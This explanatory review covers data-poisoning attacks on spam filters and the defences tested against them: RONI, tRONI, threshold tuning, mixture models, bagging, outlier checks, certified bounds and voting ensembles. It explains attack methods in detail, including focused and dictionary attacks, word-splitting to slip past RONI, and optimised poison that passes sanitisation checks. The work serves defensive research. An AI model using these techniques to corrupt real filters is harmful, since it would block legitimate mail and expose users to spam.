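Nelson and colleagues found in 2008 that RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary mail. It did slightly better in the 2010 trial, removing 7 per cent of the attack messages when the attacker guessed 10 per cent of the target's tokens and 25 per cent when the attacker guessed them all. The 7 per cent rate is only about twice the rate at which RONI rejects ordinary spam. According to Barreno and colleagues, the rate rises because an attack message that contains more of the target's tokens also overlaps more with other legitimate mail, including the quiz sets.

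The table shows what happened to the targets when the filter used RONI.

| Tokens guessed | Target classified as ham | Target classified as unsure | Target classified as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 21% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 36% | 59% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 19% | 61% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 19% | 62% |
| 100% | 21% | 13% | 66% |

The top row adds up to almost 103 per cent, which is more than rounding could explain. The 2.7 per cent is probably the error, since the other two figures add up to 100 and no targets went to spam at this level without RONI.

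RONI helped most against the best-informed attackers. When the attacker guessed every token, the filter classified 21 per cent of the targets as ham with RONI and none without it. But four out of five targets were still not classified as ham, and two thirds went to the spam folder.

RONI removed a quarter of the attack messages and saved a fifth of the targets, which is a little surprising. If it had removed two or three of the ten messages in every attack, it would have saved far fewer, because a previously unseen word that scores 0.98 after ten attack messages still scores 0.97 after seven or eight. RONI probably caught nearly all the messages aimed at some targets and almost none of those aimed at others, since the messages in one attack contain the same guessed tokens and so do about the same harm to a quiz set.

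If so, RONI mainly protects targets that resemble the rest of the user's mail. A bid full of names the customer has never seen would be among the least protected.

The customer could add any earlier bids from the same rival to the quiz sets, but one or two would not be enough. In the worked example, RONI allows an average loss of up to 3.6 ham verdicts, so an attack that affected only two quiz messages would pass. The customer would need a separate quiz set for bids, with its own threshold, and would have to know in advance that someone might attack the bids.

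### The cost in time

RONI runs a small experiment for each candidate. Barreno and colleagues mention three pairs of sets in one place and five classifiers in another, so each candidate required new verdicts on 300 to 500 quiz messages. For an organisation that receives 10,000 messages a week, that comes to three to five million verdicts a week, plus the extra training.

In the researchers' experiments, RONI made training take roughly a hundred times as long. They had not optimised their program, and they pointed out that several computers could share the work.

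Much of the extra training seems avoidable for SpamBayes. The researchers trained a full classifier several times for each candidate, but SpamBayes stores what it learns as counts. A program could add one to the count of each token in the candidate, run the quiz, and then subtract one again. It would still have to score the quiz messages, though it could skip any that contain none of the candidate's tokens if it ignored the slight dilution of other words. This shortcut doesn't work for learning methods that aren't based on counting.

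### New spam and new correspondents

RONI can also make the filter slower to learn. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a new type of spam that differs from earlier spam and resembles legitimate mail. When the user correctly labels it as spam, RONI may reject it. They found this effect hard to quantify and weren't sure it would matter in practice.

RONI could reject new kinds of spam that the filter should learn from. Suppose spammers start sending fake meeting invitations. Training on one of these as spam raises the scores of words such as "agenda", which also occur in real invitations, so some ham in the quiz sets may get worse verdicts. Training would also help the filter recognise the next fake invitation, but RONI can't measure that benefit because the quiz sets contain no fake invitations yet.

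New legitimate mail has the same problem. The first advertisement from a shop the user buys from looks much like spam, and training on it as ham may lower the scores of words that identify spam in the quiz sets. If RONI rejects the advertisement, the filter will keep marking the shop's mail as unsure, no matter how often the user corrects it.

These errors can perpetuate themselves. In the version of RONI that Huang and colleagues describe, the defender permanently removes rejected messages. If only accepted messages can join the trusted set, a new type of spam that RONI rejects will never appear in the quiz sets, so RONI will keep rejecting it. Letting every new message join would add messages written by an attacker to the trusted set.

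### The need for a clean start

The procedure assumes that the defender already has trustworthy messages with correct labels. This may be true for a new filter whose owner checks the first thousand messages by hand, but may not be for a filter that has trained on incoming mail for years.

Suppose 1 per cent of the trusted set already consists of dictionary messages. A random training set of 100 messages then has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. A classifier trained on such a set already makes the errors that RONI tests for, so adding another dictionary message does much less harm. If it did no harm in those sets, the average loss of 7 ham verdicts in the worked example would fall to about 2.6. That is within the threshold of 3.6, so RONI would accept the attack message.

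Contamination also affects the threshold, though only in larger amounts. Dictionary messages in the calibration set increase the standard deviation, so RONI accepts messages that cause larger losses. If ordinary messages caused no change and all dictionary messages caused the same loss, seven dictionary messages among the 50 calibration messages would move the threshold beyond that loss, however large it was. RONI would then accept every further dictionary message.

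Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, also objected that RONI requires a sizable clean set. They implemented a version that doesn't need one. It goes through the training data several times and tolerates less harm each time. The early passes remove only the most damaging examples, so later passes can test the rest against cleaner data. As far as they knew, nobody had implemented or evaluated this version before. It doesn't reduce the computation RONI needs, because the number of classifiers to train still grows in proportion to the training set.

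### Messages that are harmless one at a time

RONI tests each candidate message alone, but an attacker can send many. Suciu and colleagues warn that examples with little individual effect may escape RONI and still cause errors when the learner trains on all of them.

The quiz message with twenty words shows how this could work against a spam filter. One dictionary message containing all twenty words raised the quiz message's score from 0.01 to 0.99. Suppose the attacker splits these words among ten messages, each with one of the ten hammy words and one of the ten unseen words. Adding any one of them to the training set leaves the quiz message's score at about 0.01, so RONI does not reject it. If the filter trains on all ten, the hammy words again move too close to 0.5 to count, the unseen words score 0.84, and the quiz message scores 0.99.

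Splitting the list requires the attacker to send more messages, as it does when the filter limits the tokens it learns per message. An attack with 101 messages becomes one with 1,010. RONI might also catch some of the split messages, because some real quiz messages are close to a threshold and a small change in score may be enough to change their verdicts. The 2010 trial tested only complete lists, so it doesn't show how many split messages RONI would catch.

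An attacker can also test messages before sending them. Suciu and colleagues designed an attack, StingRay, that does this. The attacker starts with an ordinary example that has the desired label and already resembles the target, then changes a few of its features to make it more similar. The attacker then in effect runs RONI on the altered example, training a substitute classifier on whatever data are available and measuring how much the example harms it. If the harm exceeds a set limit, the attacker discards the example and makes another.

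The procedure continues until the substitute misclassifies the target. The attacker then checks that the substitute's overall accuracy has not fallen too far, so that the victim is unlikely to notice the attack. The attacker also makes extra examples in case the victim's defences remove some.

Suciu and colleagues argue that RONI relies on keeping the training set secret. StingRay gets around that secrecy because the attacker only needs data similar to the victim's. For an attack on a spam filter, a public mail collection might be similar enough, although it would lack the victim's names and topics.

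They report that StingRay got past three defences, including one they had adapted to deal with targeted attacks. They tested it on an image classifier, a detector of malicious Android apps, a program that predicted software exploits, and another that predicted data breaches. None of these was a spam filter, and none used SpamBayes's learning method. The focused attack hardly needs such refinements, since most of its messages already pass RONI.

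### Working backwards from a lost message

Suciu and colleagues adapted the RONI defence into a targeted version they call tRONI. It replaces the quiz set with the single message that the attacker wanted to block. The defender has to know which message this was and its correct label.

The defender first chooses a list of thresholds, from high to low, and then goes through the training examples in random order. For each example, tRONI does the following:

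1. Draw n small subsets of the training data, leaving out any examples already rejected, and make sure that a classifier trained on each subset gives the target its correct label.
2. Add the example to each subset and train n new classifiers.
3. Count how many of them now misclassify the target.
4. Reject the example if this share exceeds the current threshold.

After testing every example, the defender repeats the process at the next threshold with the examples that remain. Suppose n is 20 and the thresholds are 50, 30 and 10 per cent. An example that makes 8 of the 20 classifiers misclassify the target has a share of 40 per cent, so it survives the first pass and fails the second.

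Suciu and colleagues found that the subsets had to be small enough for a single example to make a difference, which is also why RONI uses small training sets. They tested the examples in random order because the result can depend on which ones tRONI tests first.

They did not try tRONI on email, but the SpamBayes formulas suggest that it would easily catch a simple focused attack. If the target is like the quiz message in the earlier example and the training set is small, one attack message containing all the target's words moves the target from clear ham to clear spam. The usual RONI test would miss this attack because its quiz sets contain other messages.

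The defence comes too late for the first targeted message, however. The customer can run tRONI with the bid as the target only after learning that the filter blocked it, perhaps because the rival telephones to ask about the bid. The customer can then remove the attack messages the test finds and retrain the filter so that the rival's next message gets through.

An attacker can again divide the target's words among several messages, so that each has little effect on its own. This is riskier for the attacker against tRONI than against RONI with a clean trusted set. tRONI draws its subsets from the contaminated training data, so some will already contain several parts of the attack, and one more part may be enough to make tRONI reject the message. Lower thresholds would catch more of these messages but would also reject more harmless ones. Suciu and colleagues expect an arms race between defenders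 who set the thresholds and attackers who know about the thresholds.

### Testing the whole filter before using it

The defender can also test the retrained filter as a whole, which takes less computation. An article about attacks on DeepQuarantine, a filter made by the security company Kaspersky, on the company's research site Securelist recommends keeping a benchmark set of examples with known correct results to check the model's accuracy. If the retrained filter does much worse than the old one, the defender can keep using the old one.

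Testing the retrained filter on a benchmark takes one extra test per retraining, while RONI takes several per message. The benchmark test would also reveal a dictionary attack split among many messages, because it measures their combined effect, but it can't identify the messages responsible. If it reveals a problem, the defender could leave out the whole week's mail, but the filter then wouldn't learn about that week's new spam. Alternatively, the defender could use RONI to search for the harmful messages. Using RONI only then would avoid most of its computation in ordinary weeks, though it might still miss messages that do little harm individually.

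The benchmark can miss the same kind of attack as RONI's quiz sets. Securelist describes an attack meant to send all mail from one company to quarantine. A benchmark would reveal this attack only if it included enough mail from that company.

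## What other defences have been tried?

In 2008 Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that adjusts the thresholds for turning message scores into verdicts. The defender adjusts them after the filter has trained on all the mail, including the poison.

### Moving the thresholds

The dynamic threshold defence sets new score thresholds to counter a dictionary attack, which tends to raise the scores of spam as well as ham. If all scores rose together, ham would still score lower than spam, and the new thresholds could separate the two again.

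The defender splits the training set in half, trains a filter on one half and uses it to score the messages in the other. For any possible threshold t, the defender then calculates:

g(t) = spam scoring below t ÷ (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

When t is low, hardly any spam scores below it, so g is close to 0. When t is high, hardly any ham scores above it, so g is close to 1. The defender sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. Nelson and colleagues also tried 0.10 and 0.90, which narrow the range of scores labelled unsure.

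The following table gives invented figures for a poisoned filter that scores 2,500 ham and 2,500 spam messages.

| t | Spam below t | Ham above t | g(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25 | 475 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 300 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 200 | 0.60 |
| 0.999 | 1,900 | 100 | 0.95 |

The thresholds would be 0.30 and 0.999. The filter would accept 2,025 of the 2,500 ham messages and send only 100 to the spam folder. But it would mark three quarters of the spam, 1,875 messages, as unsure.

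The real experiment used the same kind of inbox as the main dictionary-attack test and had a similar but more extreme result. The filter never classified ham as spam and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure, but it marked almost all the spam as unsure, even at an attack fraction of 1 per cent.

The utility function probably contributed to this. It fixes the ratio between two kinds of error but doesn't limit the number of unsure verdicts. At the upper threshold, 19 spam messages must score below t for every ham message above it. If poisoning leaves a few dozen ham messages with very high scores, the threshold has to rise past hundreds of spam messages to reach that ratio. SpamBayes scores also cluster near 1. A spam message that scored 0.97 before the attack can rise by only 0.03, while ham can rise by much more, so the gap between them shrinks even if their order stays the same.

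The defence keeps legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but it puts nearly all the spam in the unsure folder, along with some ham. The user has to search that folder for the ham, and so sees the spammer's advertisements.

The defence does have two advantages over RONI. It needs no trusted messages, and it takes one extra round of training instead of several for every message. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and were still exploring other ways to choose the thresholds. They tested the defence only against dictionary attacks. It would probably do nothing against a focused attack, which barely changes the scores the defender uses to calculate g.

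### Giving the poison its own component

RONI normally needs trusted messages to start from. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes Spam Filters*, by Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018), presents a defence for filters whose training data may already contain poison. They assume the attacker sends mail from an address already known for spam, so that the mail is automatically labelled as spam.

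Their filter is a version of naive Bayes that counts every occurrence of a word. It describes ham by one list of word frequencies and spam by another. When poison enters the spam data, the filter averages it with the real spam, and the resulting list describes neither of them well. The defence therefore allows spam to have two lists, called components, and tries to get the poison into the second. It works as follows:

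1. Start the first component with the word frequencies of all the mail labelled spam, poison included. Start the second with the word frequencies of ham. Assume that each component accounts for half the spam.
2. For every message labelled spam, calculate the probability that it came from the second component.
3. Recalculate both components from the spam data, weighting each message by these probabilities. Recalculate each component's share of the spam too.
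4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.
5. Compare the result with an ordinary model that has one component. If the ordinary model is preferable, keep it.
6. Otherwise, find the component whose messages the filter would mostly assign to ham, and discard it.

Steps 2 to 4 are the expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard way of fitting a mixture. The probability in step 2 is

r = β₂ · ∏ λ₂(w) ÷ (β₁ · ∏ λ₁(w) + β₂ · ∏ λ₂(w))

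where β₁ and β₂ are the shares of the two components, λ₁(w) and λ₂(w) are the frequencies of word w in them, and the products run over every word occurrence in the message.

The procedure can still separate poison from real spam, even though the first component starts out contaminated. Suppose half the messages labelled spam are poison written to resemble ham, and a certain word makes up 1 per cent of the words in ham and 0.1 per cent of those in real spam. The word then makes up 0.55 per cent of the words in all messages labelled spam, so it is 1.8 times as frequent in the second component as in the first. A poison message with ten such words is about 400 times as likely to have come from the second component. Real spam fits the first component better for the same reason. After one round, most of the poison has moved to the second component, which makes the first one purer and the next round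 easier.

The defender therefore needs clean ham but not clean spam. A simpler version for retraining starts from a model trained before the attack. It builds the second component from the new messages, giving more weight to those that look like ham.

Step 5 uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a model on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each number that has to be estimated. In this filter, a second component adds more than 19,000 word frequencies to estimate, so it must improve the fit a great deal to give a better score. In the retraining tests, Miller and colleagues found that the model with two components scored better at every attack strength above zero that they tried.

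### Attack messages of ordinary length

Miller and colleagues trained the filter on 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam messages from the TREC corpus and tested it on 3,994 others. They gave each attack message the length of a randomly chosen real spam message and drew its words at random according to their frequencies in ham. They added as many as 100,000 of these messages.

In the retraining test, the accuracy of ordinary naive Bayes fell rapidly only beyond about 20,000 attack messages. That is two and a half times the number of real spams, and more than half the training set. The defended filter's accuracy stayed around 0.9 at every attack strength.

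The attack needs so many messages because its words occur at the same rates as in ham. Mixing ham-like text into the spam data brings each word's frequency there closer to its frequency in ham, but never past it. A word that indicated ham before the attack still does, only more weakly. The table shows this for a hammy word, which is ten times as frequent in ham as in real spam, and a spammy word, for which the ratio is reversed. The calculation assumes that attack messages are as long as real spam on average.

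| Attack messages | Hammy word: frequency in ham ÷ frequency in spam data | Spammy word: frequency in spam data ÷ frequency in ham | Hammy words needed to offset one spammy word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 7.4 |

Evidence for both spam and ham weakens, but the evidence for ham weakens faster, so legitimate messages with a few spammy words are the first to be misclassified.

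Miller and colleagues also tried a stronger attack using only the 8,645 words more frequent in ham than in spam. Ordinary naive Bayes lost accuracy even faster, while the defence still worked well. Leaving out the other words makes the remaining ones more frequent in the attack mail than in real ham. If they make up 70 per cent of ham text, for example, each is about 1.4 times as frequent in the attack mail as in real ham. With 20,000 attack messages, the hammy word in the table then becomes slightly more frequent in the spam data than in ham, and so starts to count as evidence of spam.

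An attack with 20,000 messages looks weak compared with the Berkeley dictionary attack, which did serious damage with 101, but the difference is smaller when measured by the amount of text. At an attack fraction of 1 per cent, the Berkeley attack's Usenet messages contained about three quarters of all the tokens in the training data. The two filters also count words differently. Still, the result suggests that an attacker who does not use very long messages must send many ordinary ones to damage a filter's general performance.

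### How far the mixture defence can be trusted

In the retraining tests with the stronger attack, the mixture put every attack message in the second component at every attack strength except 10,000 messages, where it misplaced one.

When the attack was in the original training data, the defended filter did about as well as ordinary naive Bayes against weak attacks and far better against strong ones. Miller and colleagues tested only the weaker word choice in this case, reasoning that the stronger one requires knowing the true spam frequencies, which even the filter's designer would not have.

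An accuracy of 0.9 means about 400 errors in 3,994 test messages, and the figure doesn't distinguish lost ham from missed spam. If the errors were evenly divided, the filter would lose about one legitimate message in ten, the level at which Barreno and colleagues expected users to find a filter unusable.

The defence also depends on the poison resembling ham and being plentiful enough to get its own component. Ten focused attack messages among thousands of spams would probably not improve the fit enough to justify the 19,000 extra numbers a new component needs. Even if they got their own component, they might look more like spam than ham apart from the few poisoned words, and the filter would then keep them.

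Miller and colleagues discuss two harder cases. An attacker who could poison both ham and spam would be harder to isolate, and they left this to future work. Spam also changes without any attack, so a new component might contain a new kind of spam that the filter should learn. They expect an attack to usually be closer to ham than new spam is, which might let a model with more components tell the two apart. But spam that imitates legitimate mail, such as a fake meeting invitation, would be hard to classify this way.

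### Training many filters on resampled mail

Bagging is a general technique for training many classifiers on different samples of the same data and combining their predictions. To make each sample, the defender draws messages at random from the training set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original set. Some messages appear several times in a sample, and about 37 per cent don't appear at all.

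*Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2011) proposed bagging as a defence. Earlier work had found that bagging can reduce the influence of outliers (examples unlike the rest), particularly when the most extreme ones are sampled less often. Biggio and colleagues argued that poison is a kind of outlier. They tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and on a system for detecting intrusions over the web, and described their preliminary results as very promising.

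Judging by the SpamBayes formulas, the adjusted sampling seems to matter much more than the voting. If every message is equally likely to be drawn, each sample from a training set with 101 dictionary messages will contain about 101 of them. All the classifiers then learn roughly the same wrong scores, so voting changes little. The table shows how the token score of the rare word from the earlier example changes when attack messages are drawn less often. The word occurs in 5 of 5,000 ham messages and no real spam, and its score before the attack is 0.04.

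| Chance of drawing an attack message, relative to other mail | Attack messages in an average sample | Token score of the rare word |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 101 | 0.95 |
| One tenth | 10 | 0.66 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 0.19 |

At one hundredth, the word counts as evidence for ham again. But the defender can reduce the chance of drawing the attack messages only if they stand out as unusual. A message with 90,000 different words is easy to spot, while a focused attack message of ordinary length is much harder. Unusual legitimate messages would also have less influence on the filter, as they do under RONI.

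### Discarding outliers

Deleting outliers before training is simpler, if the defender can recognise them. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied how much harm an attacker could still do to a filter with this defence.

They represent each message as a list of word counts, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per word. The average of all spam messages is one point in this space, and the average of all ham messages is another. The defender applies two checks. The sphere check discards a message if it is too far from the average of its own class. The slab check considers only the line that runs through the two averages, and discards a message if it lies too far along that line in either direction from its own class average. In symbols, a message x with label y passes if

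‖x − μ(y)‖ ≤ r and |⟨x − μ(y), μ(y) − μ(other)⟩| ≤ s

where μ(y) is the average of the message's class, μ(other) is the average of the other class, and r and s are limits set for each class.

The sphere check should easily stop the original dictionary attack. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared word counts, so a message that contains 90,000 words once each is about 300 units from an empty message. An ordinary message of 290 different words is about 17 units away.

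A distance limit leaves a subtler attacker more freedom. A message that differs from the average by one occurrence of each of 225 words is 15 units away, and so is a message that differs by 15 occurrences of a single word. Because the limit has to allow for harmless variation in thousands of words, an attacker can use all of the permitted distance on the few words that matter. The slab check reduces this freedom by limiting movement in the direction that separates spam from ham.

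### A bound on the damage

A defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against a cleverer attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit on the damage from any attack that adds a given amount of poisoned data.

Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which is 0 for a message classified correctly by a clear margin and at least 1 for a misclassified one. The average loss is therefore never lower than the error rate.

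For any fixed set of weights θ, they define

U(θ) = L(θ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here L(θ) is the average loss on the clean training data, ε is the amount of poison relative to the clean data, and the maximum is the highest loss under θ of any labelled message that passes the checks. If the clean loss is 0.10, the worst permitted message has a loss of 2 and ε is 3 per cent, U is 0.10 + 0.03 × 2, or 0.16.

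No attack of that size can push the trained classifier's average loss on the clean data above 0.16. Training finds the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so that total can't exceed the total for θ. An attacker raises θ's total the most by putting all the poison at the message where θ has the highest loss. Losses are never negative, so the trained classifier's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed its total loss.

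Any weights θ give a valid limit U on the damage, so the defender looks for weights that make U small. The algorithm finds the worst permitted message for the current weights, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and repeats. The messages it finds also form a real attack. If that attack does almost as much damage as U, the limit is close to the most damage that any permitted attack can do.

The limit depends on new mail resembling the clean training data closely enough to give a similar loss, and on the classifier changing little when outliers are removed from clean data. Calculating the limit also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for assessing a defence at the design stage. It doesn't guarantee the performance of a filter in use.

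### Text is harder to protect than images

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class averages, which no real defender would know. With this advantage, the two checks protected two image collections well. Even when the attacker added poison equal to 30 per cent of the clean data, no attack the researchers tried raised the error rate above 4 per cent on either collection. The calculated limits were 7 per cent for handwritten digits and 10 per cent for photographs of dogs and fish.

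Text did much worse than images. On IMDB film reviews, poison equal to 3 per cent of the clean data raised the error rate from 12 to 23 per cent. The Enron spam corpus, with 4,137 training emails and about 5,200 distinct words, was also significantly easier to attack than the images. On Enron, the calculated limit was far above the damage done by the best attack found, so it is a less useful guide to how much damage is possible. Like email, IMDB reviews contain a large number of distinct words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the weakness on IMDB to these words, which give an attacker room to craft poison that passes the checks.

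A real defender has to calculate the class averages from data that may contain poison. On the digits, an attacker with 30 per cent poison could shift the averages enough to turn the slab and get poison past it that the original check would have discarded. The error rate rose to 40 per cent. The digits remained safe at 5 per cent poison or less. Small attacks have difficulty moving the averages, so this attack matters less at the fractions of around 1 per cent used in the Berkeley experiments.

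### Poison that passes the checks

A year later, the same three researchers designed poisoned data to pass five different checks (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*). Each check discarded the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class.

| Check | Messages it discards |
|---|---|
| Distance | Those far from the average of their class |
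| Slab | Those far from that average along the line between the two class averages |
| Loss | Those that a classifier trained on all the data fits badly |
| Singular-value decomposition | Those that don't fit the main patterns of word use in the data |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

One of the two main ideas behind the attacks is to put the poison messages close together. Sixty similar messages are near neighbours of one another, so they don't look isolated as a single strange message would. The classifier is also more likely to fit a tight group, because fitting one message then fits them all, and this lowers the loss that the loss check measures. Koh and colleagues proved that, for this kind of classifier and under certain conditions on the checks, copies of just two messages, one labelled spam and one labelled ham, can have the same effect as any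 more varied set of the same size. A defender looking for exact duplicates would miss the copies if the attacker made small random changes to them.

Grouping doesn't defeat the distance and slab checks, because a few messages hardly move a class average. The attacker instead searches for the most harmful messages that pass these checks.

Koh and colleagues ran the search in three ways. One, the influence attack, starts with mislabelled copies of real messages and repeatedly adjusts their word counts to increase the classifier's loss on test mail. After each adjustment, it moves any message that violates the constraints to the nearest point that satisfies them.

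The other two attacks begin by choosing a decoy, a set of bad weights that the attacker wants the classifier to learn. The attacker finds candidates by training on the clean data plus mislabelled test messages. The KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions in optimization theory, then uses the fact that training stops when the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out:

Σ(clean) ∇ℓ(θ) + Σ(poison) ∇ℓ(θ) = 0

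Here ∇ℓ(θ) is the direction and strength of one example's pull at the decoy weights θ. The attacker can calculate the first sum, then must find permitted messages whose combined pull is equal and opposite. The min-max attack instead repeatedly adds the message that the current classifier fits worst, out of those that the decoy fits well. If training ends near the decoy, the poison has a low loss and passes the loss check.

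The table shows the results on the Enron spam corpus with poison equal to 3 per cent of the clean data, or about 124 messages. Koh and colleagues tested each attack against the five checks separately, and the error rates are for whichever check worked best.

| Attack | Error rate | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
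| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

On the 1,035 test emails, the strongest attack increased errors from about 30 to about 245. A fuller version of the influence attack, which updates the checks as the poison changes, produced a higher error rate than the 18.3 per cent in the table. Koh and colleagues give the rate as 21 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. With 1 per cent poison, its error rate was 13 per cent.

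Without the decoy, the loss check held the min-max attack to a much lower error rate of 10 per cent. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the checks, which shows that testing a defence only against attackers who don't account for it can be misleading.

They also examined regularization, which keeps a classifier's weights small. Stronger regularization generally made attacks against the distance check more harmful, even though it limits how far any one message can change the weights. A more restricted classifier is less able to fit both the clean mail and the poison, so it makes more errors on the clean mail.

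### What the attacker needs to know

These attackers know far more than the Berkeley ones. They know the clean training data, the defender's training method and even the test messages. Koh and colleagues justify this assumption on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. The results show that the checks do not protect reliably, but a spammer who has never seen the victim's mail would probably do less damage.

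When the defender's training method differed from what the attacker expected, the attacks still beat four of the checks, but the loss check significantly reduced the damage. A defender could use this by keeping the filter's details secret or changing them occasionally, though an attacker could respond by choosing poison with an even lower loss.

The attacker can also choose labels. In the influence attack on this corpus, where 30 per cent of the mail is spam, about 30 per cent of the poison has to enter the training set labelled as ham. The Berkeley attacker couldn't arrange this, because their mail always gets the spam label. Koh and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who could only add real test messages with the wrong labels, and found that attack much less effective.

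The poison in these experiments consists of word counts, which need not form sentences. A person who read the messages might find them odd, but odd text is common in spam. The attacker would still have to write mail that the filter's tokenizer turns into those counts, including the counts for header tokens, and the experiments did not include that step.

### Guarantees from voting

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal (2022)* argues that these checks fail because they all assume poison lies far from clean data. It lists several defences that change the training instead, including a 2020 method by Levine and Feizi that uses an ensemble, a group of models that make each prediction together.

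An ensemble can guarantee a limit on an attack's effect if each training message goes to only one classifier, unlike in bagging, where copies of the same message reach many. Suppose a fixed rule divides 10,000 clean messages and 101 attack messages among 500 classifiers. The attack can then affect at most 101 of them. If a legitimate message would have received 400 votes for ham and 100 for spam without the attack, it still gets at least 299 for ham and at most 201 for spam. The limit holds whatever the attack messages contain, so it covers focused attacks too.

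The drawback is that each classifier learns from very little mail, about 20 messages in this example. That is as few as in the 2008 trial of RONI, where one ordinary spam could change several verdicts. Using fewer classifiers would give each one more mail, but the ensemble needs at least 203 to be sure of outvoting 101 poisoned ones, which leaves fewer than 50 messages each. A larger inbox doesn't help if the attack grows in proportion. At an attack fraction of 1 per cent, the number of classifiers must be more than 2 per cent of the number of training messages, so each still gets fewer than 50.

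## Do the attacks work on other kinds of filter?

Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley attacked only SpamBayes, which they chose partly because it relies entirely on machine learning. They expected the attacks to work on two other free filters, BogoFilter and SpamAssassin, because, they wrote, all three use the same basic learning algorithm and differ mainly in how they split messages into tokens. But they claimed only that the other two might also be vulnerable and that the size of the effect could vary.

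It is reasonable to infer that the attacks would work on any filter that keeps a separate count for each word, because a single attack message can raise thousands of counts. Ordinary words also damaged the naive Bayes filters in the tests described earlier, although those filters combine their word scores differently.

Tokenization could matter more than the Berkeley paper suggests. A filter might count pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. A list of 90,000 words contains only 89,999 of the about 8 billion possible pairs, and few of the pairs in the list would occur in real mail. The attacker would have to send passages of real text instead, which would include many common pairs but miss most of the rare ones. A focused attack would lose less of its effectiveness, since a contractor with a copy of the bid's template could reuse whole sentences from it.

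### When the learner is only one part of the filter

SpamAssassin also differs from SpamBayes in that its learner is only one component of a broader filter, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. Other tests affect the verdict too, which limits the damage.

For example, a filter might add up points from many tests and classify a message as spam at 5 points or more. Suppose the learner can add at most 3.5 points or subtract at most 2. If poisoning makes the learner give a colleague's letter the full 3.5 points, the letter still gets through unless other tests add another 1.5. But suppose a shop's newsletter gets 2 points from the other tests, and the learner used to subtract 2. If poisoning makes the learner add 3.5 instead, the newsletter's total rises from 0 to 5.5 and the filter classifies it as spam.

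The attack would mostly block legitimate mail that already looks a little like spam. This makes a dictionary attack less likely to make users turn off the filter. It also makes a focused attack less predictable, because the attacker can't control how the target message scores on the filter's other tests.

Combining several components in a filter can also help an attacker. If the other components label the learner's training data, the attacker only has to write messages that those components will classify as spam. Kaspersky's researchers exploited this weakness when they attacked their own filter.

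### Why a long word list may fail against other learners

Linear classifiers, such as the support vector machine described earlier, add up word weights and, like many other filters, don't keep separate word counts. Training adjusts all the weights together and usually favours small ones. The effect of an attack message on one word's weight therefore depends on what else the message contains.

This should make a dictionary attack much weaker. Suppose training has to raise an attack message's total by 1 for the filter to classify it as spam. If the message contains 90,000 words, raising each word's weight by 1/90,000 is enough. The total of a legitimate message with 290 of those words then rises by only 290 ÷ 90,000, or about 0.003. Further copies of the attack message add little, because the filter already classifies them correctly. In SpamBayes, by contrast, every copy counts in full against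 every word, however many words the message contains.

A focused attack should work better. If the attack message contains the same 290 words as the target, raising the attack message's total by 1 also raises the target's total by 1. Any filter has to classify two messages the same way if they look identical to it. If it learns to classify the attack message as spam, it will misclassify the target too, unless it can distinguish them by their headers or by words that the attacker failed to guess.

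This calculation is rough because it leaves out the clean mail, which also affects the weights, and assumes that training continues until the weights settle. Some classifiers instead adjust once after each message, and a very long message could change their weights much more. An attacker can also abandon the word list and design messages specifically for a linear classifier, as in the attacks on sanitized Enron data described earlier.

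### Searching for the most harmful example

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how an attacker could calculate a harmful training example. Blaine Nelson had led the Berkeley work on SpamBayes.

A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes, with a margin on either side. Only the examples on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary affect where the boundary lies. To have any effect, an attack example must therefore end up in one of those positions.

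The attacker also needs a validation set, a collection of correctly labelled examples on which to measure the damage. The aim is to find the attack example x that maximises the loss, the measure of error described earlier, on this set:

L(x) = Σ max(0, 1 − y(k) · f(k))

The sum runs over the validation examples. The correct label y(k) of example k is +1 or −1, and f(k) is the score the classifier gives example k after training on x.

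The search works as follows:

1. Copy an example from the class under attack and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the classifier with this example included.
3. Calculate which small change to the example would increase L fastest.
4. Make a small change of that kind and retrain.
5. Repeat until L hardly rises any more.

Step 3 is difficult because changing the attack example also changes the trained classifier. Biggio and colleagues solved this with the conditions that every trained support vector machine must satisfy, which give linear equations for how the classifier responds to a small change in the attack example. The equations hold only while the same training examples stay on the edge of the margin, so the search has to take very small steps. With a linear classifier, the loss can keep growing as the attack example moves further from real data, so the researchers also limited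 how far the example could move.

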